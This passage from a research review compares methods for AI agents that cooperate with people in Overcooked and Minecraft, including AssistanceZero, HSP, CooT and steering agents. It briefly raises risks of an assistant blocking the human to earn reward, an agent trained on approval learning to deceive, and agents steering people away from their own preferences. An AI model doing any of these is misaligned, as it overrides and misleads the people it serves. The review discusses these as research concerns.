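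Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the human from acting and placing the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It uses a neural network with a memory of the game so far, which produces four outputs:

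- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks
- how much reward the players are likely to earn from this point
- which block probably belongs at each position
- what the human will probably do next.

During training, the assistant chooses each move by searching ahead. It tries out an action in simulation, draws a likely human action from its predictions, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals:

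Σ_θ p(θ | h) R(s, a, b; θ)

where h is the history, including the simulated moves. It repeats this many times and favours the actions that lead to more reward. The search is adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, where the rules and the goal are known.

The table shows results with the same simulated human on houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
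|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| First PPO version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search and used only the network, so AssistanceZero's advantage did not come from extra computation during play. In a separate test, a version without memory built nothing useful, as one would expect if the assistant has to infer the goal from earlier moves.

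Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each built a house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after they removed one or two wrong ones.

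The study is good evidence that an assistant can infer a goal it has not been told, at least for houses similar to those in its training. However, the researchers gave each participant a house to build and displayed its outline in the game. Nobody chose a house or changed their mind halfway through, so the study did not test whether the assistant could serve preferences that people brought with them.

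### The need for a human model

The assistant can infer what people want only if it knows how their behaviour depends on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this inference requires assumptions about people, and in an assistance game those assumptions come from the human model.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build the house by maximising the reward. They completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. They also predicted people's actions very badly, and assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other models. Both models had exactly the right goal, so the problem was how they pursued it. Three models trained only to imitate people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The most useful models combined imitation with search and built at roughly a human pace. They needed only 18 recorded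 games from five people as data.

One response is to help people without inferring their goals. *AvE* (2020) proposes an assistant that increases a person's empowerment, meaning their ability to affect the environment. For example, it clears a path and leaves the person to decide where to go. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops this idea into a method that works in Overcooked. The assistant learns which states a person's actions tend to lead to, and acts to increase the influence of those actions. In the tomato kitchen, it might keep a pot free and leave both ingredients within reach. This would suit a partner who tends to give way, because the assistant has no reason to insist on onions. But empowerment is less useful for deciding what to do when the assistant has to act on one goal or another, such as when it is holding an onion and the only free pot is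 empty.

### Reading actions as signals

The assistant's starting beliefs can also leave a person unable to get what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates this with a person and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are in place, and the person adds the third before the robot adds the fourth. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants A will therefore start at the side, but a person who wants B could start in either place.

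Suppose that the robot's initial belief in A is p, and that it takes moves literally, as if the person were building alone. If the person places a block at the side, the robot's belief in A becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

When p is below 1/3, this is below 1/2, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side and again completes B, so a person who wants A has no way to get it.

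Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat the person's first move as a signal. Someone who wants B and is working with a literal robot that occasionally makes mistakes does better to start on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal, whereas starting at the side makes a mistake more likely. If people who want B start on top, a block at the side must mean A. A robot that reasons this way can identify the goal after one move, whatever it believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this gives the best possible strategy for the whole game if every goal has its own signalling move and the person loses no reward by signalling. The strategy is also fast to compute, which is unusual for assistance games.

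The solution relies on people sending the signal. If 20% of people want A and the rest want B, the literal robot, which always builds B, is right 80% of the time. If nobody signals, half of those who want B will start at the side, and the robot that reads signals will build A for them, so it will be right only 60% of the time. The robot that reads signals does better on average than the literal robot only if more than half of the people who want B deliberately start on top.

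Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this kind of objection by arguing that a robot that reads signals gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. The example partly supports this. Anyone can get the right shape from this robot after learning how it interprets signals, while a fifth of people can never get it from the literal robot. But the paper contains no human study, so it doesn't show how readily people would learn the signals.

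### Learning over many rounds

An assistant that interacts with a person repeatedly may not need any initial beliefs about the person's goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the human's preference can change every round. The human acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both then receive the same reward. The paper compares the total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned.

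Their algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that amount in the long run. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. After T rounds, the average shortfall from the 63% is roughly proportional to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that links human actions to the assistant's strategies, halving it takes only about four times as many.

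These guarantees rest on three assumptions that a stranger in a kitchen would not meet. The assistant must see the reward after every round, but a partner's reward is usually hidden. The human must follow a particular algorithm that changes strategy only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. The human's preferences may change, but not in response to earlier rounds, which excludes a person who comes to hate onion soup because the assistant keeps making it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences do respond to earlier play.

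### When the partner's wishes should not decide

The human's reward may also be a bad objective. If a player enjoys spoiling soups, an assistant that maximises that player's reward will help to spoil them. The environment reward may represent people who are not in the game, such as restaurant customers waiting to eat. An assistant that served only the cook's tastes would let them down. An agent that acts for someone with separate goals, as in the work of Taylor-Davies and colleagues, cannot simply adopt its partner's goals either.

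A developer could put the customers' interests into the shared reward, but would then have to decide how much they count against the cook's. The developer could instead set a minimum average score and let the agent satisfy its partner as long as the average doesn't fall below it. With the partner who gives way, a minimum of 6 points would let the pair cook tomato every time, while a minimum of 8 would require onions in half of the games. Developers probably know more about how much soup the restaurant needs than about how much a stranger enjoys tomatoes, so the minimum may be easier to choose than λ. However, it would not stop the agent from satisfying harmful wishes that don't lower the score.

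The case for the environment reward is much weaker when nobody else depends on the result. If someone is playing Overcooked at home for fun and wants to make tomato soup, an agent that forces them to make onion soup earns points that may not matter to anyone.

### What a high score leaves out

The choice of objective also affects how researchers should measure success. The partner who gives way produces a score of 10 but gets nothing from the game, so the agent would look like an ideal partner if researchers measured only the score. Yu and colleagues noted that this could happen in their own study, since people asked to score highly might adapt to the agent. They therefore examined what the players did as well as the score.

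*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measures cooperation directly by counting how often one player's action makes another player's action possible, such as when one player puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. This exchange counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players were not just passing it back and forth. In the final study, 31 participants played with four kinds of agent in two layouts: Forced Coordination, where making soup requires both players, and Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional.

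| Agent | Forced Coordination: points | Forced Coordination: constructive exchanges | Counter Circuit: points | Counter Circuit: constructive exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method | 56.9 | 11.4 | 76.2 | 1.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 44.1 | 8.7 | 50.0 | 0.9 |
| HSP | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41.1 | 1.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 35.3 | 7.1 | 22.6 | 1.0 |

The score and the number of constructive exchanges were strongly correlated in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). We can learn little about the agents from the strong correlation, because every agent there averaged about four exchanges per 20-point soup, as one would expect if each soup needs three onions and a dish to cross the counter. The weak correlation is more informative, because it shows that a team can score well in Counter Circuit with hardly any cooperation.

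In Counter Circuit, the agents also failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the exchanges that people started. When Biswas and colleagues used a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter, the HSP and fictitious co-play agents never used the onions and scored nothing. HSP's failure is surprising, since Yu and colleagues found that it passed onions over the same counter more often than other agents. Training with varied rewards does not seem to guarantee that an agent will respond to what its partner offers.

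Biswas and colleagues tried adding a bonus for constructive exchanges to the training reward. In early experiments, the agents cooperated more and scored about as well as before. But neither the score nor the number of exchanges measures what the partner wants. If a person who prefers tomatoes gives way and starts passing onions, both go up. If the agent leaves that person alone with a pot and a pile of tomatoes, there are no exchanges, but the person may be happy.

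The obvious alternative is to ask people, and in this case that would probably reveal the problem. But Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people can be fooled into approving of unhelpful actions, so an agent trained on approval may learn to deceive. In their Minecraft study, the researchers could also count how many actions people needed to reach their goal, but only because the researchers had chosen the goal.

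### When different preferences do no harm

An agent whose preferences differ from a person's can sometimes help more than one that shares them. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study an algorithm that picks a shortlist for a person who sometimes makes mistakes when choosing from it. In one example, Alice prefers the first of three routes, then the second, then the third, but 10% of the time she confuses the first two and picks the second. Unlike Alice, a map application ranks the third route above the second, so it shows her only the first and third, and she always picks the first.

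Song and colleagues prove that the effect depends on which items the algorithm and the person rank differently. If the algorithm copies the person's ranking but swaps two items, the person does better on average when those are the two they value least, and worse when one is their favourite. When only the favourite has any value, the best algorithm ranks it first and the others in the reverse of the person's order. For items in between, a swap tends to help if some other item is much more valuable, the person is reasonably accurate, and the two items are far apart in the person's ranking. It hurts if the person makes many mistakes or if both items are close to the top.

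In this model, the person always makes the final choice, and their favourite option usually remains available. But an agent that drops onions into someone's tomato soup, or blocks the way to an ingredient, takes that option away. An agent with its own preferences is less of a threat if it only brings ingredients to the counter and the person decides what goes in the pot.

Choosing whose reward to maximise is harder when one algorithm serves many people. Song and colleagues show that the algorithm with the highest total benefit can leave some people worse off than if they had chosen alone. For example, if 99% of people share one ranking and 1% have a completely different one, the algorithm will follow the majority's ranking. Adding some randomness to the shortlist can help, because an occasional extra item is valuable to the few who want it and easy for the others to ignore.

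Another simulation used about 5,000 real rankings to model a restaurant that offers three of five kinds of sushi. Customers varied in how accurately they recognised what they liked. At most levels of accuracy, the menu with the highest total benefit left more people worse off than a menu based on the most common ranking did. As customers became more accurate, fewer of them benefited from any fixed menu.

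## Whether varied partner rewards help with real people

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) trains an agent with partners whose rewards the developer draws at random. In the 60-person study by Yu and colleagues, participants preferred HSP in four of five kitchens, and it scored clearly higher in two. The study seems to be good evidence that varied rewards help with real people, but other researchers have since tested HSP with people and found less consistent results.

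### Rankings from 145 people

Wang and colleagues had 145 people play in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Each person played one 400-step game with each of seven agents in each kitchen, in random order. The researchers then ranked five training methods by their results with people and checked which kinds of simulated partner gave a similar ranking.

| Kitchen and partner | HSP | Maximum entropy | Fictitious co-play | Li and colleagues' method | Self-play | Correlation with people |
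|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Coordination Ring, behaviour-preferring | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring, human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring, self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit, people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Counter Circuit, behaviour-preferring | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
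| Counter Circuit, human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit, self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

When paired with people, HSP ranked third in Coordination Ring and first in Counter Circuit. It ranked fourth in both kitchens when paired with self-play partners, so a researcher who tested only with those partners would have underrated it.

The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation,

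1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

With only five methods, high correlations can easily arise by chance. Five of the 120 possible rankings (about 4%) would reach 0.90 or more. Plain self-play also comes last in every row, which raises all the correlations. Without it, the correlations in the two kitchens are 0.80 and 1.00 for behaviour-preferring partners, and 0.40 and −0.80 for self-play partners. Behaviour-preferring partners still do better, but this depends on the order of four methods in two kitchens.

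These correlations suggest that partners with unusual habits are better stand-ins for people than self-play agents are, but they do not show that an agent should train with such partners. HSP's own ranks are more direct evidence on that question, and they are mixed.

### The study with 36 people

The least favourable result for HSP comes from *CooT*, which compared four agents in Coordination Ring. Each of the 36 participants played eight 200-step games in a row with one agent, rated it, and moved on to the next. The order was random, and participants knew the agents only by colour.

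| Agent | Average score | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adaptivity | Participants who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Maximum entropy | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

Teams with HSP delivered about two soups per game, compared with about three for teams with CooT. Of the 36 participants, 21 made negative comments about HSP, more than for any other method, compared with 11 for maximum-entropy training. Several people complained that HSP blocked their way or stood still, and one found it "less confident" about what to do.

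It is hard to tell how reliable the 12.5-point gap between maximum-entropy training and HSP is, because the margins on the scores (±5.1 and ±5.2) are not defined in the results table. If they are standard deviations across participants, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If they are standard errors, the gap is only about 1.7 times its own standard error, before accounting for the same people having played with both agents.

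CooT's lead over HSP is easier to explain. CooT keeps a record of its last five games with a partner, while HSP keeps a record of only the current game, so playing eight games in a row gave CooT an advantage. But this difference in memory cannot explain why maximum-entropy training also beat HSP, since those two agents had the same kind of memory.

The simulated results from the same kitchen did not predict this outcome. In simulation with behaviour-preferring partners, HSP averaged 41.1 points, maximum-entropy training 40.3, CooT 38.3 and imitation 26.2. The rank correlation between these scores and the scores with people is −0.40, though the top three were too close in simulation for their order to mean much. HSP scored about the same with people as in simulation, while the other three agents scored 13 to 25 points more with people.

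### Results by kitchen

The studies' results conflict less when separated by kitchen. The table includes the 31-person study by Biswas and colleagues, which also tested HSP.

| Kitchen | Study | HSP's place by score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Yu and colleagues | About level with three others |
| Coordination Ring | Wang and colleagues | Third of five |
| Coordination Ring | *CooT* | Last of four |
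| Counter Circuit | Yu and colleagues | First of four |
| Counter Circuit | Wang and colleagues | First of five |
| Counter Circuit | Biswas and colleagues | Third of four |
| Forced Coordination | Biswas and colleagues | First of four |
| Many Orders | Yu and colleagues | First of four |

HSP did not come first in Coordination Ring in any of these studies. In the study by HSP's own developers, it was the only kitchen where participants preferred maximum-entropy training to HSP. The 36-person study therefore tested HSP in the kitchen where it was already weakest. In Counter Circuit, HSP came first in two studies but scored well below the best agent in the study by Biswas and colleagues.

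Only Yu and colleagues tested HSP with people in kitchens that had tomatoes. They reported that in Distant Tomato, where onion soup is the faster way to score, HSP averaged 340.3 points with people who preferred onions, compared with 343.7 for fictitious co-play. Preparing for tomato cooks therefore lowered HSP's score very little when its partner wanted onions.

Across all participants, HSP scored 15 to 19 points lower than fictitious co-play. Most of that gap therefore seems to come from games with people who didn't prefer onions. HSP may have helped them make tomato soup, which takes longer, and so lost environment reward by doing what its developers intended. With only 12 people in this kitchen, the difference could also be due to chance.

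### Nothing to prefer and a reason to score

The 145-person and 36-person studies both used kitchens that served only onion soup. In both, the researchers asked participants to cooperate with the agents and score as high as possible. Wang and colleagues also paid participants 50 to 65 yuan depending on performance, with 5 yuan extra for reaching 160 points with any agent in a kitchen.

For these participants, the fixed-reward assumption was close to true. In the onion and tomato matrix, watching the partner before choosing helps only if some partners insist on tomato. If nobody can cook tomato, watching only lowers the agent's reward. An agent trained with reward-varied partners could therefore score slightly worse in such a study even if it would do well with people who have other aims.

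The 36-person study is still evidence about that drawback, since HSP scored 24% less than maximum-entropy training. That is a large loss if most people just want to make soup. An agent that has trained with many unusual partners may hesitate when it meets an ordinary one, which would fit the complaints about HSP standing still.

If onion-only kitchens give people little chance to act on their own preferences, HSP's first places in Counter Circuit can't show that it handles such preferences well either.

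Simulated results suggest that kitchens with more recipes would be a better test. Wang and colleagues found that adding recipes widened the differences between methods, and that a larger partner pool clearly helped only in those kitchens. In *CooT*, HSP and maximum-entropy training scored almost the same in the ordinary Coordination Ring, but with five kinds of soup, HSP averaged 29.4 points and maximum-entropy training 16.6. However, the test partners in both studies had event-based rewards like those of HSP's training partners, so the gap might not be the same with people.

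### Different agents under the same name

Studies that compare HSP with maximum-entropy training do not all train the agents in the same way. Yu and colleagues trained the ego agent for 100 million steps, with 300 parallel games. *CooT* lists 10 million steps and 100 parallel games for this stage of both methods.

Yu and colleagues used those smaller numbers in an earlier stage, to train the individual partners. The list in *CooT* may therefore contain a copying error, or the paper's baselines may have had a tenth of the usual training. Running fewer games in parallel would probably hurt HSP more than it would hurt maximum-entropy training, because HSP's varied partners make learning less stable.

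The maximum-entropy agent also varies between studies. Its original code used a network without memory for the ego agent, and Yu and colleagues found that adding memory helped. They also drew training partners with equal probability instead of choosing difficult ones more often. In Counter Circuit, this change raised the agent's average score with human proxies by about 14 points in one starting position and 11 in the other. Wang and colleagues kept the rule that favours difficult partners, which may have helped HSP finish ahead in their Counter Circuit ranking. However, HSP also beat the stronger version when Yu and colleagues tested both with people, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation.

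Extra training rewards for intermediate steps, such as picking up a dish, matter even more. *CooT* reports that without these rewards, HSP's score in Coordination Ring fell from 41.1 to 10.2 and that of maximum-entropy training fell from 40.3 to 4.6. Its own method did not use them. Changes like these can outweigh the effect of varying the partners' rewards, so a study can attribute a difference to the partner pool only if it trains all its agents in the same way.

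### Test partners from the same list of events

HSP may also look better in simulation because its training partners resemble the test partners, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranked second with their behaviour-preferring partners but third with people. This drop is consistent with an unfair advantage in simulation, but a difference of one place in one kitchen is weak evidence.

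*CooT* checked whether its training and test partners were too alike by comparing their choices in 10,000 random situations. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is larger the more the choices differ. The training partners differed more from the test partners (0.331) than a completely random policy did (0.298), so the test partners were not copies of the training partners.

But the rewards of both groups came from the same list of events, and partners with similar preferences can act differently. For example, two cooks who avoid dishes may take different routes around the kitchen.

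Testing with people removes this advantage, which may partly explain why HSP did relatively worse with them in the 36-person study. It can't be the only reason, because CooT also learned from behaviour-preferring partners and did better with people than any other agent in the study.

### Newer studies without HSP

Some of the best recent results with people come from studies that did not test HSP. The 73-person study by Zhang and colleagues compared CECP, which varies both partners and kitchens, with five other agents, none of which had trained with randomly drawn partner rewards. The 66-person study of PIP, which predicts its partner's movements, also did not include HSP.

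Results from separate studies cannot be combined to rank CECP and HSP reliably. CECP beat maximum-entropy training with people, and maximum-entropy training beat HSP in the 36-person study, but the two studies used different maximum-entropy agents. Both studies also used onion-only kitchens, so their results could not show which method would work better for someone who wanted tomato soup.

The questionnaire in the CECP study would not have settled this either, because it did not directly measure what participants wanted. The closest question was whether they enjoyed playing with the agent, and a person can enjoy a game without having a particular goal in it.

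Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested a different idea with 30 people. Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering, first trains a varied set of teams. In addition to the environment reward, players in these teams earn a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A network then learns to recognise which of the teams the current game resembles. The value of the game so far, h, is

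Q(h) = Σₘ p(m | h) S(m)

where p(m | h) is the estimated resemblance to team m and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the agent earns a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few steps. Suppose there are two teams, with scores of 1 and 0.2. If the resemblance to the better team grows from 30% to 60%, Q rises from 0.44 to 0.68, an increase of 0.24.

Sheng and Paleja compared their steering agent with agents from maximum-entropy training and GAMMA, which generates its training partners from recorded games. Ten people played alone with each agent, and the other 20 played in pairs, with two people and one agent in a kitchen. In one kitchen, where onions have to be passed from player to player before they reach a pot, people playing alone with the steering agent averaged 251.4 points, compared with 217.0 for maximum-entropy training and 173.7 for GAMMA. The steering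 agent also scored significantly higher than both with pairs of people in Forced Coordination. These results come from two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size.

The study shows that steering people can raise the score, but it does not show that steering helps them get what they want. If the best training teams all cooked onions, the bonus would encourage the agent to steer someone who prefers cooking tomatoes towards onions. Sheng and Paleja also tested language-model partners with agreeable, extraverted and neurotic personalities. The personalities affected how the partners worked together, for example whether they offered items or waited, but did not give them a different dish to aim for.

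### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would give people outcomes to choose between and measure whether they got the one they preferred. Yu and colleagues' study already had two of the necessary parts, kitchens with tomatoes and a period of free play. Its participants ranked the agents by helpfulness, but the rankings did not measure how far each person achieved a particular goal.

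The experiment would use at least one kitchen with several recipes and one with only onions. Each participant would play with four agents: one trained with HSP, one with maximum-entropy training, one with CECP, and one that adapts over several games, such as CooT. All four would have the same network size, amount of training and extra rewards. The developers would train each method several times and randomly assign each participant one of the resulting agents from each method, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that one unusually good or bad training run would not decide the result.

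Before playing, some participants would write down what they would like to do in the kitchen. Others would receive a goal on a card, such as "serve tomato soup" or "keep the middle counter clear". A comparison group would only try to score. The agents would not see any of these goals. Written preferences are people's own, but may be vague or change during the game. Assigned goals are easy to measure, but people may not care about them unless the researchers pay them for success.

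Some of the goals should not correspond to any event used to train HSP. If HSP helps people cook tomatoes but keeps putting dishes on a counter they want clear, its benefit depends on whether the developer guessed the preference in advance.

For every game, researchers would record the environment reward and the person's progress toward their own goal, as a fraction of their progress with a human partner who knew the goal. Suppose someone who wants tomato soup serves eight with an informed human partner. With one agent, the team makes ten onion soups, for 200 points and a personal result of 0. With another, it makes six tomato soups, for 120 points and a personal result of 0.75. Reporting only the environment reward would make the first agent look better.

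The pattern of results would help to separate the competing explanations.

| Possible result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| HSP does better than maximum-entropy training only with people whose goals differ from the score | Practice with varied rewards helps with other aims |
| HSP does equally well in onion-only kitchens with people who play for the score | HSP benefits from wider experience of the game |
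| CECP matches HSP with every kind of goal | Varied kitchens make varied rewards unnecessary |
| CooT falls behind in the first game but leads after several | The agent needs time to learn what its partner wants |

Such a study would need more people than most of the earlier ones had in each kitchen. Suppose that the researchers want to detect a difference of 20 points, or one soup, between two agents, and that this difference varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 40 points. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

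(1.96 + 0.84)² × 40² / 20² ≈ 31 people

for each kind of goal. With 12 people, as in each of Yu and colleagues' kitchens, the difference would have to be about 32 points. If only a fifth of people have a preference that conflicts with the score, the researchers would have to recruit more than 150 to find 31 of them. Assigning goals would make the study much smaller, but would leave open how often people have such preferences of their own.
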